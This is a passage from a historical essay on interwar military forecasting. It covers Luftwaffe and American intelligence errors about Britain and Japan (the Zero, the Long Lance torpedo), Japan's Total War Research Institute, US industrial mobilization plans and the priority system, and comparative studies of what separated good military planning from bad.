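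The officers were right that people in London had been afraid in 1938, but they mistook the response to one crisis for a permanent weakness. That conclusion also suited an air force that wanted credit for the Munich Agreement.

*Luftwaffe Air Intelligence During the Battle of Britain* blames later German failures on poor organization, the low standing of intelligence officers and almost no coordination. About eight German agencies collected information on air matters, and only two of them reported directly to the air staff's intelligence branch. British factories built more than 450 aircraft a month in 1940, which confounded German analysts, according to WW2 Today's *The Role Of Intelligence In The Battle Of Britain*. The RAF's Fighter Command had a much greater shortage of trained pilots than of aircraft, so the Germans were also concentrating on the wrong weakness.

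### The Zero

Pyke finds that American officers judged Japan's strategy and industry accurately throughout the interwar years but often misjudged its tactics and technology. In the 1920s they correctly reported that Japan copied foreign aircraft, but they were still reporting this in the late 1930s, when Japan was designing its own.

The Zero, a Japanese naval fighter, first fought over China in 1940. That November, a source rated "reliable" described it as having two engines, one pulling and one pushing, and the American attaché thought the design came from a Dutch Fokker. In January 1941, the Japanese let an assistant attaché sit in the cockpit of a Zero at an exhibition. He reported its engine power, weight and materials, but some readers accused him of underestimating the weight and exaggerating the speed.

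American engineers could not understand why anyone would build a fighter as light as the Zero. Japan had trouble making powerful engines, so the designer saved weight by leaving out pilot armor and self-sealing fuel tanks. This gave the plane enormous range and made it very agile at low speed. Pyke judges that it outclassed the Wildcat, the US Navy's main carrier fighter in 1942, in nearly every aspect of performance. American officers had correctly reported that Japanese industry was weak, but did not consider that a good designer might work around the weakness.

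They made the same error with other aircraft. In July 1939 an assistant attaché photographed three B5N torpedo bombers and estimated their performance well, except for their speed. The B5N was then the best carrier attack aircraft in the world, but nobody who handled the reports pointed out that it was an original Japanese design. Attachés had collected good evidence about both planes, so these were mainly failures of interpretation.

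### The Long Lance

The torpedo that Westerners later called the Long Lance was harder to find out about. It entered service in 1935 and burned its fuel with oxygen, so it left almost no wake. It carried nearly 500 kilograms of explosive and, depending on its setting, could reach 48 knots or travel 40 kilometers. It was 24 inches in diameter, while the Americans believed Japanese ships used 21-inch torpedoes.

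In March 1937 the American naval attaché and his assistant visited Japan's main torpedo school. They asked whether the Japanese navy was considering torpedoes larger than 21 inches in diameter. Their hosts answered that such a torpedo would be too cumbersome for destroyers, then hurried them off to see a 21-inch one. The visitors believed the answer, although Japanese ships had carried 24-inch torpedoes since the early 1920s.

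By April 1940 the attaché's office had heard about 24-inch torpedoes from so many sources that it suggested Washington should take the reports seriously. It also reported that Japanese cruisers and destroyers carried three torpedoes for every tube. In October 1942 the Office of Naval Intelligence still credited the *Takao*-class cruisers with eight 21-inch tubes, when they had sixteen 24-inch ones, and it did not accept the larger size until April 1943. Pyke estimates that Japanese cruisers and destroyers could fire more than twice as many torpedoes in a battle as the Americans expected.

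Japanese secrecy kept the Americans from learning about the torpedoes' oxygen fuel, but they had reports about the torpedoes' size and reloads and ignored them.

### Why new weapons were hard to see

Thomas Mahnken, whose book on interwar American intelligence Pyke draws on, emphasizes mirror imaging but warns against blaming every failure on prejudice. Japanese secrecy and rapid technical change also made Japanese forces hard to assess. The pattern of American errors supports his emphasis on mirror imaging. The Americans judged Japanese battleships fairly well because both navies used them in much the same way. They did worst on torpedoes and night fighting, where the Japanese had developed their own methods. The US Navy had taken torpedoes off its cruisers, so its officers had little reason to expect another navy to make them a main weapon.

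A true report of a new weapon can also look just like a false rumor. Informants rated "reliable" described Japanese cruisers of about 17,000 tons with 11-inch guns. The United States ordered six large cruisers of the *Alaska* class to counter them, but the Japanese ships did not exist. When Japan learned of the *Alaska* class, it ordered large cruisers of its own but never started building them. Believing more of the surprising reports would have revealed the Long Lance torpedo sooner, but it would also have led to more mistakes like this one.

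Older histories, including John Dower's, blamed American errors mainly on racism. Pyke thinks secrecy was the root cause and points out that American reports on Japanese aviation in the 1920s were accurate, even though the people who wrote them held many of the same prejudices. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Japan really did depend on foreign designs in the 1920s, so a prejudiced officer and a careful one would have reached the same conclusion. The better test came when Japan became less dependent on them, and officers then dismissed good evidence from their own attachés. Their preconceptions affected which reports they believed, although secrecy also reduced the number of reports.

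### Japan's forecast of its own defeat

In October 1940 the Japanese government set up the Total War Research Institute. Its job was to study national policy, not to advise the government, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political*, a history of Japanese strategy. In August 1941 its members played the role of a cabinet and worked through imagined events up to October 1942.

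Their reports survive in an English translation, *Records of the Progress of Theoretical Maneuvers for Total War*. Code letters stand for the countries, but most are easy to guess. In November 1941 the mock cabinet invades what is evidently the Dutch East Indies, after failing to get the materials it wants by negotiation. In December the premier urges caution about fighting the United States, but the military high command insists on war. Air raids early in 1942 burn down 32,000 houses in Tokyo. The Japanese fleet then wins a great battle against the main American force, but American air and submarine attacks keep getting worse. By July the high command is asking for more supplies than the country can produce, and the ministers are arguing about whether to attack the Soviet Union as well.

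The players were wrong about the naval battle and expected heavy air raids on Tokyo three years before they came. But they correctly saw that victories at sea might not stop American attacks or solve Japan's shortages. Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026), a blog post, reports that the institute concluded in late August that Japan would lose a war with the United States, and that the War Ministry and army intelligence had made similar estimates.

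The government therefore already knew what the institute was warning about. In *A High-Stakes Gamble*, a review of Eri Hotta's *Japan 1941*, Kingston (2014) reports that the government put American industrial output at 74 times Japan's. Japan also bought 90 percent of its oil from the United States. Many leaders privately doubted that they could win, but each waited for someone else to stop the move toward war. Senior officers also feared that younger ones might assassinate them if they appeared weak.

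After the United States cut off the oil in the summer of 1941, those who favored war argued that Japan would only get weaker by waiting. They therefore treated the figures showing that Japan would lose a long war as a reason to start fighting soon. In October 1941 Japan's leaders were confident that the opening operations would succeed, and they were right. In *Japan’s Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941*, Moriyama questions the common belief that the Japanese were "information illiterate". The institute's study supports him, since Japan's leaders had good information about the long war and went ahead anyway.

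### Which errors mattered

The table separates the errors by where they mainly arose.

| Error | Where it arose | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Size and guns of the *Yamato* class | Collection | Little, since aircraft sank both ships |
| Japanese cruisers that did not exist | Collection | The United States ordered six large cruisers |
| Size and number of Japanese torpedoes | Collection, then interpretation | Heavy losses in night battles |
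| Performance of the Zero | Interpretation | Shock and losses in the first months of war |
| Purpose of the German bomber force | Interpretation | A settlement looked more attractive to Britain in 1938 |
| British and French willingness to fight for Poland | Interpretation | Attacking Poland looked safer to Germany |
| Japan's prospects in a long war | Use | Japan started a war that its own experts expected it to lose |

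Pyke argues that accurate estimates of strategy and industry mattered more to the United States than errors about weapons, because it planned to fight a long war. A 1927 American report totalled the oil available to Japan and found it far too little for such a war. Later reports described shortages of skilled workers, machine tools and metals in Japan's aircraft industry. These weaknesses did cripple Japan. By June 1944 its fleet was burning unrefined oil from Borneo, and in 1945 an American mechanic counted more than 1,000 abandoned aircraft around Clark Field, most of them missing only one small part. Pyke cites the historian H. P. Willmott's calculation that if Japan had sunk every major American warship at the start and lost none of its own, the United States would still have had the larger fleet by mid-1944.

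This is a strong argument about who would win, but the early losses still mattered. On 30 November 1942, nearly a year into the war, eight Japanese destroyers off Guadalcanal sank one American heavy cruiser and badly damaged three more with torpedoes. Captains who had known how far those torpedoes could run might have kept their distance or turned away sooner. Pilots learned to cope with the Zero fairly quickly because survivors could describe it. A torpedo that left almost no wake and came from farther away than captains expected was much harder to learn about.

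Better estimates of weapons would not have prevented the largest defeats, though. The Philippines fell mainly because no fleet could relieve them, and knowing the Zero's speed would not have changed that. Pyke is probably right that errors about technology made the defeats of 1941–42 worse without being their main cause.

The Americans' accurate estimate of Japan's weakness misled them about whether Japan would attack. In December 1940 the secretaries of state, war and the navy considered a Japanese campaign in Southeast Asia and thought it "more probable" that Japan would try to get what it wanted without war, partly because its forces were already stretched. According to *Realistic Caution and Ambivalent Optimism*, American officials saw that Japan stood to lose more than it could gain and assumed that Tokyo would decide as they would have. They came to rely on American forces in the Far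 East to deter an attack. Better spying could not have fully corrected this in 1940, because Japan had no firm plan to attack the United States until the autumn of 1941.

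## Industrial surveys and plans for mobilizing the economy

American officers who expected to wear Japan down in a long war were relying on American industry, which had fallen short in the First World War. American firms had been filling French and British orders for much of the 32 months before the United States entered that war, yet American troops fought largely with French and British weapons. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996) quotes David Lloyd George, the wartime British prime minister, calling this failure "one of the inexplicable paradoxes of history". Benedict Crowell, the assistant secretary of war, concluded that preparedness was not "largely a question of trained manpower", according to a U.S. Army history of mobilization.

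### A mandate, a school and a survey

In June 1920 Congress made the assistant secretary of war responsible for buying the Army's supplies and for planning how industry would turn to war production. The assistant secretary set up a Planning Branch in 1921, and for more than a decade no other office did this planning. The Army and Navy Munitions Board, created in 1922 to coordinate the two services, did little until a reorganization in 1932.

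The General Staff, which planned operations, had little respect for the industrial planners. General Charles Summerall, chief of staff from 1926 to 1930, forbade his officers to cooperate with them and called one of their leaders a "traitor" and a "scoundrel". As a result, operational plans took little account of supply. In 1936 the Army's supply staff calculated that it could feed, move, shelter and partly equip the men it would call up in the first 30 days of a war, but could not supply them with airplanes, tanks, anti-aircraft guns, heavy machine guns, gas masks, radios and several other items.

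The Army Industrial College opened in 1924 with nine students and a five-month course. Its founders wanted to train officers to direct war production, which they thought had been mistakenly left to financiers such as Bernard Baruch, head of the War Industries Board in 1918. Students wrote papers on questions such as how a pipe-organ factory could make saddle frames. General Hugh Johnson, who had worked on mobilization in the First World War, complained in the late 1930s that most of the instructors "never even ran a peanut stand". The college had trained about 1,000 officers by December 1941, but its graduates made up at most 2 percent of the Army's wartime procurement officers.

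The planners also surveyed factories and assigned them products to make in wartime. By 1940 they had surveyed 30,000 firms, which supplied 70,000 items the Army needed. The survey records listed what each firm could make, how well, how fast and at what price. By 1941 the stacked records were more than four feet high, according to Defense Media Network.

A survey could not show whether a company that had never made a weapon could make one. The War Department's solution was the "educational order", a small contract that let a firm make a few weapons and find production problems before a war. But Congress did not authorize such orders until 1938, which left little time to use them.

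### Waiting for M-Day

After two outlines in the early 1920s, the planners produced four Industrial Mobilization Plans. *Apt Pupil* (Irish, 2006) credits Dwight Eisenhower, then a War Department staff officer, with writing the first detailed one.

| Plan | Who would run the war economy | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | A war cabinet of service leaders and the heads of four new agencies | Plans for priorities, price controls and government corporations |
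| 1933 | A more centralized War Industries Administration | Seven draft bills for Congress; the first plan that both services approved |
| 1936 | A War Resources Administration, which would do the other agencies' work until they were ready | Only 75 pages, including the draft laws |
| 1939 | One administrator above all the other agencies | 18 pages, plus more than 100 pages of annexes |

All four plans depended on Mobilization Day, or M-Day, which the planners expected to coincide with a declaration of war. Congress would then quickly pass the necessary laws, and a powerful new agency would take charge of the economy. The planners found it inconceivable, "in the light of American practice and thinking", that the country would start mobilizing before it was at war. This forecast, which was more about politics than industry, fitted the experience of 1917 but was wrong.

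The plans also assumed a war on one front and did not provide for arming allies, although American firms had supplied Britain and France before 1917. The 1930 plan had no office to collect statistics, and it proposed bypassing existing government departments, which antagonized them. The later plans repeated these faults. Baruch reviewed the 1936 plan and objected that it neglected civilian needs and gave military officers too large a role.

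Staff shortages were partly to blame. Until July 1940 Congress allowed only 93 General Staff officers to serve in Washington, and they also had to plan operations.

### The War Resources Board

In August 1939 Louis Johnson, the assistant secretary of war, got President Roosevelt's permission to appoint a War Resources Board to review the latest mobilization plan. Edward Stettinius, the chairman of U.S. Steel, led it. Time magazine listed the other members as three current or former executives of large companies, a physicist and an economist. None of them represented labor or agriculture.

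Johnson hoped that the board would become the powerful central agency if war came. Draper (1939), an American socialist, quoted the official announcement's promise that it would then become an executive agency "with broad powers". Other critics saw the board as a scheme to drag the country into war and put the economy under military control. The board endorsed most of the 1939 plan, but Roosevelt dissolved it that November and kept its report secret.

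The report also contained a poor forecast. According to *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996), the board thought the country did not need more capacity to make steel or aluminum. Aluminum production tripled between 1941 and 1943, after the government offered the main producer, Alcoa, generous terms for building new plants.

### Rearming in peacetime

Instead of mobilizing on one day, the United States rearmed gradually while still at peace. War spending rose from about a tenth of nonwar spending in 1939 to almost half in 1941, and munitions output more than tripled during 1941. Roosevelt set up one agency after another to manage the work:

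- The National Defense Advisory Commission (May 1940) had seven advisers but no chairman and no power to give orders.
- The Office of Production Management (January 1941) had two heads, William Knudsen of General Motors and the union leader Sidney Hillman.
- The Supply Priorities and Allocations Board (August 1941) had Donald Nelson, a Sears executive, as its director. Nelson worked for Knudsen but could now give orders to Knudsen's office.
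- The War Production Board (January 1942) put Nelson in sole charge, though he let the services go on buying their own weapons.
- The Office of War Mobilization (May 1943), under James Byrnes, could settle disputes among all the others.

| Matter | Interwar plans | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A single day, with a declaration of war | Gradual rearmament from 1940 |
| Central agency | One powerful agency from the start | Five agencies in three years |
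| Buying weapons | The services negotiate prices instead of taking bids | Allowed from July 1940, though some bidding continued into 1942 |
| Priorities | A system prepared in advance | Several agencies issued ratings, which soon lost their value |
| Materials | Central control, but with poor estimates of needs | Allotments of steel, copper and aluminum from 1943 |
| Labor | A centralized federal labor agency | Separate bodies for disputes, wages and manpower |
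| Finance | Laws to control prices and profits at once | Tax relief and loans for factories from 1940; broad power over prices and wages from October 1942 |
| Allies | No provision | Enough equipment sent abroad for about 101 American-style divisions |

Finance was one reason the plans were hard to apply before the country was at war. In 1940 manufacturers feared being left with useless weapons plants if no war came, as many had been after 1918. The government could not compel them to build, so it let them write off the cost of new munitions plants against their taxes over five years. The Senate Finance Committee approved the measure 11 to 10.

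Companies also preferred making goods for civilians, who had money to spend again after the Depression. In July 1941 Leon Henderson, the official responsible for prices and civilian supply, ordered a cut in car production. The Office of Production Management, which business executives dominated, objected, and Roosevelt gave that office control of civilian supply. The last civilian car came off the line on 10 February 1942. During the war the car companies made more than half of the country's aircraft engines and about 80 percent of its tanks and tank parts.

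### How priority ratings lost their value

Under the priority system, officials at first rated military contracts A, B or C, with ten grades in each letter, and manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first. Many officials rated every contract A-1 so that they could not be blamed for delays. Prime contractors, who could rate their own orders to suppliers, also chose A-1. Landon-Lane and Rockoff write that the rating became merely a "hunting license" for materials. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, and it later added AA and AAA ratings above them.

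New priority grades could not solve the problem, because they only determined who received metal first. To know whether there was enough for everyone, officials needed good estimates of what each program would use. The Munitions Board had estimated that an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of war, but the real figure was nearly a million tons.

### The feasibility dispute

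In January 1942 Roosevelt called for 60,000 airplanes that year and 125,000 the next. American factories never reached the second target, even in their best year, 1944, when they made about 96,000. The Army and Navy also had large programs, and nobody had checked whether the country could carry out all of these plans at once.

Three economists at the War Production Board, Simon Kuznets, Robert Nathan and Stacy May, challenged the goals. According to *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001), Kuznets and Nathan based their case on gross national product, the value of everything the economy produces, and on the size of the labor force. HistoryNet explains that the military thought in terms of finished weapons, while the economists looked at the steel, copper and rubber needed to make them. If the programs competed for materials, the country might get tanks without treads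 and aircraft without spark plugs.

Setting goals too high could reduce useful output. The government helped build factories that had no prospect of getting enough raw materials. Locomotive plants switched to making tanks when the country needed locomotives more.

The economists' report of September 1942 infuriated Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, the head of Army supply. According to a Hoover Institution review of James Lacey's *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, the under secretary of war and the Navy's procurement chief sided with Somervell. The dispute was also about whether the United States could equip a successful invasion in 1943. After two weeks the services accepted that their goals "ought not be far in front of estimated maximum production".

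The economists' method clearly improved on the interwar plans because it tested whether the separate forecasts could all come true at once. But civilians could be too cautious. In 1942 Nelson doubted that industry could supply the 10.8 million servicemen Roosevelt wanted, yet the armed forces eventually exceeded that number by more than a million, and Gropman considers them well supplied.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

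The compromise included a new system for distributing steel, copper and aluminum. Seven "claimant agencies", including the Army, the Navy and the office for civilian supplies, told the War Production Board how much metal they needed. The board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. The agencies divided their allotments among their main contractors, who passed shares on to their suppliers. Mills had to honor these allotments whatever the priority of the order.

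R. Elberton Smith's official history of the Army's economic mobilization compares the launch of the Controlled Materials Plan to D-Day. Paul Koistinen, a historian critical of the influence of big business and the military on the war economy, considers the plan of "great importance" as one part of a larger whole. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think it came too late to explain the success of American production, because munitions output was already at 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. They tested monthly output for changes in trend and found that growth in total output sped up in January 1942 and slowed around the end of 1943, but they found no acceleration that the plan could explain.

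Metal shortages were also easing by the third quarter of 1943, when the claimant agencies passed on only about 93 percent of the carbon steel allotted to them. Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilization to the California gold rush because government money drew in firms and workers.

The evidence on timing is convincing about this one plan, but it does not show that government controls in general were unimportant. In 1941 car companies could already make money on military contracts, yet they kept building cars until the government ordered them to stop. Output sped up just as that order was taking effect, so profits cannot be the whole explanation.

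### Wedemeyer's 215 divisions

In July 1941 Roosevelt asked the services what the country would have to produce to defeat its potential enemies. Earlier estimates were out of date, partly because Lend-Lease, the program of aid to the Allies begun that March, was taking equipment intended for American forces. *The Victory Program*, a chapter of the Army's official history, reports that George Marshall had recognized how much uncertainty the aid would cause. Major Albert Wedemeyer, a graduate of the German staff college, prepared most of the Army's part of the answer.

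Wedemeyer estimated that the Army, including its air forces, would need 8.8 million men, and it reached about 8.3 million. But he expected about 215 divisions, and the Army raised only 89. He called for 61 armored divisions and 61 mechanized infantry divisions. The Army formed 16 armored divisions and no mechanized ones.

The error arose partly because Wedemeyer allowed one support soldier for each combat soldier, an outdated ratio for an army with so many vehicles and such long supply lines. Lend-Lease also took equipment that new divisions would have needed. Marshall also deliberately stopped at ninety divisions, a mid-war decision that Matloff, in *The 90-Division Gamble*, calls the boldest of his calculated risks. The Army sent its last new division overseas in February 1945 and had none left in reserve at home. The forecast of total manpower was impressive, but it was a poor guide to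 what equipment the Army would need.

Historians disagree about how much Wedemeyer's work mattered. The official histories by Mark Watson and Charles Kirkpatrick treat him as the main author of a blueprint for the war. Lacey, who gives economists the credit for American planning, thinks his role was inconsequential. Stark (2017), in *Engaged in Debate*, finds Lacey's criticism poorly supported but also rejects the official histories' view. The basic strategy already existed in Rainbow 5 and the British-American talks, but the manpower estimate was original. This middle position fits the evidence best. The estimate, though flawed, gave civilian officials a definite figure to compare with the country's productive capacity.

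### Were the plans wasted?

The best evidence that the industrial planning was useful is that more than 90 percent of the Army's negotiated wartime ordnance contracts went to firms the planners had surveyed. The services also eventually adopted the planners' procurement recommendations. Irish argues that much of Eisenhower's 1930 plan helped make the change to war production more efficient than in 1917, although the government never formally put the plan into effect.

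The figure for contracts is less impressive than it looks, because about 100 giant companies got most of the war contracts and the Army would have turned to many of them without a survey. The surveys also did not always reach the civilians who needed them. According to Bruce Catton, Knudsen was still asking car manufacturers in January 1942, a month after Pearl Harbor, whether they could make machine guns or knew anyone who could. Catton was a hostile witness, but Nelson also thought the early civilian agencies had failed to use the Industrial College's research.

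Another view is that the plans were sound but politics blocked them. The historian Robert Cuff argues that Roosevelt could not risk supporting a plan that unions, farm leaders and many of his own allies opposed. In Cuff's account, Roosevelt returned to the plan's "essential form" in 1943, after years of wasted effort. The Office of War Mobilization resembled the strong central authority that the planners had wanted, but a civilian politician ran it from the White House.

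But the planners had to forecast politics too. They knew that Congress distrusted presidential power and that unions and farmers would want a say, yet their plans depended on all of them yielding on M-Day. Even a president who liked the 1939 plan would have found little in it about how to rearm during two years of peace. The planners' surveys and purchasing methods were more useful, because officers could apply them to one contract at a time, with or without a declaration of war.

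## What comparative studies say separated good planning from bad

American industrial planners kept the same wrong assumption about M-Day in all four of their mobilization plans, but the Navy's planners gave up the through ticket after about a decade. Since the 1980s, political scientists and historians have compared cases like these to learn why some forces prepared better than others. They mostly study innovation, meaning large changes in how a force fights. This is not quite the same as foresight, because a force can change a great deal and still be wrong about the next war.

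### Civilians or senior officers

Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), compared Germany's mobile warfare, Britain's air defense and France's defensive doctrine to test two theories. According to organization theory, an armed service is a bureaucracy that protects its budget and routines, so it rarely changes unless someone forces it to. According to balance-of-power theory, a government forces that change when it feels threatened. Posen found balance-of-power theory more useful. Griffin's survey of the field, *Military Innovation Studies* (2017), notes that in Posen's account the civilians work with "mavericks", creative officers inside the service.

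In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen disputes the need for outside pressure, arguing that armed services can respond to changes in the world on their own. According to *Predicting Military Innovation*, a 1999 study by Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla for the research institute RAND, Rosen holds that a respected senior officer must have a new idea of how to fight and must create a career path that lets younger officers who share it win promotion. Rosen also denies that a service has to suffer a defeat before it will change.

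Britain's air defense is Posen's best case. Murray writes that Neville Chamberlain's government shifted aircraft orders toward fighters largely against the RAF's advice. But the ministers could buy the Spitfire and Hurricane fighters only because Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who later led Fighter Command, had set their specifications years earlier as the RAF's head of research. He also funded the first radar experiments in 1935.

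Rosen's best case, American naval aviation, has the opposite problem, because civilians helped bring it about. In the mid-1920s Congress required the captains of aircraft carriers to be aviators, which gave ambitious officers a reason to learn to fly. Some senior men, including the future admiral William Halsey, went to flight school to qualify. This is the sort of career path Rosen describes, but Congress created it by law. Admiral William Moffett ran the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 until he died in an airship crash in 1933, and Murray credits his friends in Congress with keeping him in office when more senior admirals wanted him out. In both countries, civilians and senior officers each did something the others could not.

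### Study, culture and politics at home

*Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996), edited by Murray and the historian Allan Millett, has the widest set of comparisons. Most chapters compare one kind of warfare, such as armor, amphibious landings, bombing, carriers or submarines, across three countries. The closing chapter, *Military Innovation in Peacetime*, covers how long it took to turn a vague idea into a usable force, and whether individuals or groups mattered more.

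Murray argues that forces did best when they had a specific enemy in mind, tested their ideas honestly and took study seriously. The German General Staff's entrance examination eliminated more than 95 percent of candidates. In Britain, by contrast, the tank officer Percy Hobart complained in 1938 that his cavalry officers in Egypt played polo three days a week.

Serious study was not enough, though. The French army valued its War College highly, but the high command dictated what the college taught. In the 1930s Gamelin ordered officers to get approval before publishing any article or book. One officer recalled that "a profound silence reigned until the awakening of 1940". Murray therefore has to distinguish open study from obedient study. This distinction is easy to make after a defeat, but Gamelin's order is good evidence for it because anyone could have noticed the order at the time.

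Elizabeth Kier explains the French case through domestic politics and the army's beliefs. French politicians on the left distrusted a professional army and cut conscript service to one year, and officers thought only the methodical battle suited conscripts who served so briefly. Kier argues, against Posen, that the German threat did not dictate this doctrine. Posen could answer that a defensive doctrine also suited a country that needed time for its allies to arrive.

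Germany offers some support for Kier, because its army took in masses of conscripts after 1935 and still planned to attack, though it also had a core of long-service professionals to train them. Isaacson and colleagues left cultural explanations out of their study because they thought such explanations predicted little. Griffin notes that Kier gives culture "causal autonomy" but later qualifies the claim.

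### When innovation does harm

Kendrick Kuo generalizes from his criticism of British armor to argue that innovation can weaken a force by stripping it of older skills. He thinks the danger is greatest when a service gains commitments while losing money or men, which he calls a "wicked mismatch". Officers in that position listen to radical proposals, interpret weak evidence hopefully and rush the work. In this account, conservative officers are useful because their resistance helps identify which new ideas are good.

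Kuo and Murray draw nearly opposite lessons from the British army. Murray quotes Hobart's criticism of officers who would not take their profession seriously, while Kuo sees Hobart's faith in the tank as part of the problem. Both may be right, since an army can neglect study and also accept a bold idea too easily. They agree more about Germany. Murray notes that panzer divisions made up less than 10 percent of the German army in 1940 and depended on ordinary infantry and artillery, so the Germans had kept the older skills that Kuo thinks the British lost.

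Griffin complains that scholars in this field are "remarkably conflict-averse" and present their theories as complementary, though some conflict. The sharpest practical conflict is between Posen and Kuo. Posen's theory implies that a government should overrule its generals when danger grows, while Kuo's implies that a government should be most suspicious of a bold new idea when it faces danger on a small budget.

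### Scoring the cases

The table scores fourteen cases on six features that someone could have checked before the war. A "yes" on the last feature, reliance on one untested number, counts against a plan. The result is "good" if the preparation helped in the war, even at a high cost. The scores are rough judgments, and others would change some of them.

| Case | Definite enemy and theater | Opponent free to win in tests | Results reached decision makers | Frequent revision | Useful in several futures | One untested number | Result |
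|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange, 1924–28 | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes (50,000 men) | Poor, though never used |
| Orange from 1935 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Good |
| Rainbow plans | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Good |
| Newport war games | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Good |
| Carriers in the Fleet Problems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Good |
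| American torpedoes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes (running depth) | Poor |
| Marine landings | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Good |
| German combined arms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Good until 1941 |
| British armored divisions | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Poor |
| French defense of the Meuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes (two weeks) | Poor |
| Singapore | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes (70 days) | Poor |
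| British casualty forecasts | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes (50 per ton) | Mixed |
| American industrial plans | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly (M-Day) | Mixed |
| Japan's Total War Research Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Poor, because leaders went to war anyway |

Frequent revision best distinguishes the good cases from the poor ones, since it was present in all six good cases and not fully present in any of the six poor ones. The industrial plans are the counterexample, because the planners kept rewriting them without questioning the assumption of an M-Day. The United States had more time to revise because it did not have to fight until 1941, but France had almost as long and did not revise its estimate for the Meuse even after Prételat's exercise.

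Preparations that would be useful in several kinds of war also did well. The Marines' landing manual, written for small Pacific islands, was useful in Europe too. The exception was American torpedoes, which any naval war would have required but which did not work.

Four of the poor cases relied on a single untested number, and none of the good ones did. Such a number could still lead to useful preparations, as when exaggerated British casualty forecasts encouraged the evacuation of children, which saved lives. The British armored divisions did badly even though they didn't depend on any one number.

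Having a definite enemy separated good planning from bad less clearly than Murray's argument would suggest. All the good cases had one, but so did five of the six poor cases, including the French and the planners at Singapore. Murray's claim depends more on air forces that had no particular enemy in mind, and these are not in the table.

Honest testing has a similarly mixed record. The opposing side was free to win exercises in four of the good cases and three of the poor ones. The Marines planned well without such opponents, learning to land in exercises where flags stood for the enemy. Tests often produced useful results, but commanders then explained them away. They did so after Prételat's exercise showed that the Meuse line could fall quickly, and after British infantry twice frustrated the experimental tank force.

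Getting the results to senior leaders was not enough either. Japan's leaders had sound estimates that they would lose a long war, and London received Dobbie's warning about an attack on Singapore from the north. Whether leaders acted on what they learned is nearly the same question as whether the planning succeeded, so it would be little use for identifying good planning in advance.

### Carriers in three navies

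The table compares forces with very different tasks, but *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997) compares two navies, the American and the British, that were both developing carriers. Both were short of money and bound by the same treaties, but the Royal Navy had lost most of its experienced aviators because the RAF controlled aircraft. An officer who wanted to fly had to make his career in the RAF, which promoted believers in bombing. The Royal Navy was left without an equivalent of Moffett, and its staff college had less prestige than the U.S. Naval War College at Newport.

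Britain also suffered from having started first. It had built four carriers before anyone understood how to operate large groups of aircraft, and it could not afford to replace them. The carriers' limits affected the design of British aircraft and then British ideas about how to use those aircraft. Van Tol describes the Royal Navy as "locked into learning the wrong lessons from the wrong ships". The US Navy might have made a similar mistake. In 1927 one of its boards recommended five small carriers of the *Ranger* type, which proved unsatisfactory, but the Navy completed only one.

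Kuo rejects this comparison in *Military Innovation and Technological Determinism* (2020). He argues that it assumes there was one correct way to use a carrier, which the Americans found and the British missed. Britain had bases near the places where it expected to fight, and its ships would face aircraft flying from land. He considers British carrier methods a creative response to these conditions that worked for the first couple of years of the war. This is a good defense of armored decks and small air groups, but it is less convincing as a defense of RAF control of naval aviation, since a navy preparing for the Mediterranean would also have wanted good aircraft and admirals who understood them.

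American planners also showed less foresight than the comparison first suggests. Van Tol found no record that Newport gamed operations by several carriers together in the 1930s, although Reeves commanded the whole US Fleet in the middle of the decade and could presumably have requested such games. The college knew so little about Japanese carriers that it usually gave them American characteristics. In van Tol's view, the need to cross the Pacific made carriers look useful, but technical rivalry with Britain did more to drive early carrier development. This is another reason to doubt that having a definite enemy was decisive.

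Japan is in some ways a better match for the United States, because it faced the same ocean and its navy controlled its own aircraft. *Midway Sheer Luck or Better Doctrine* argues that differences in carrier doctrine were fundamental to the American victory at Midway. But American codebreakers had told Nimitz where to expect the attack, and the same Japanese methods had worked at Pearl Harbor six months earlier. Midway was also only one battle, so it is weak evidence of how well either navy had prepared over the previous twenty years.

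### The same force with different results

Comparing two tasks within one force keeps the country and much of its military culture the same. The US Navy had the same enemy and the same war college in both cases, but it prepared well for carrier warfare and badly for using torpedoes. One difference was that Moffett accepted a high rate of damage to aircraft in peacetime so that crews could find out what worked, while the Navy would not use up live torpedoes for the same purpose. Crashes on a flight deck were also obvious, whereas the scoring rules could hide a torpedo's faults. The culture of study that Murray admires at Newport cannot explain why the Navy tested carrier aircraft hard but barely tested torpedoes.

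The German army was uneven in the same way, on a larger scale. Seeckt's committees examined its First World War tactics honestly, but Murray writes that the army did not study its strategic mistakes and went on to repeat nearly all of them. Nor did it assess with the same honesty which wars Germany could win. It prepared for a war in central Europe, but by 1942 it was fighting from North Africa to the Arctic without the supply system or intelligence to do so.

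The RAF produced both an excellent system of air defense and a bomber force that could not do what it had promised. Murray attributes the difference to Fighter Command having prepared to stop a specific enemy, the German air force, while the bombers' supporters worked from a general theory of air war. A simpler explanation fits just as well, which is that fighter squadrons could practice interceptions over England in peacetime, but nobody could rehearse breaking the morale of a German city.

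American airmen had the same difficulty. The US Army Air Corps sent many of its best officers to teach at its Tactical School, which worked out how to defeat an enemy by bombing key industries from high altitude. The instructors had no specific enemy in mind, so they used the American economy as their model. They also assumed the bombers would meet no serious defense. The Battle of Britain in 1940 gave them reason to doubt this, but they judged the battle irrelevant to American air power. In 1943 the Americans lost 60 B-17s on each of two raids on Schweinfurt, in Germany. After American air leaders adapted the doctrine to these conditions, their bombing played a significant part in wrecking the German war economy.

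### How much the comparisons can prove

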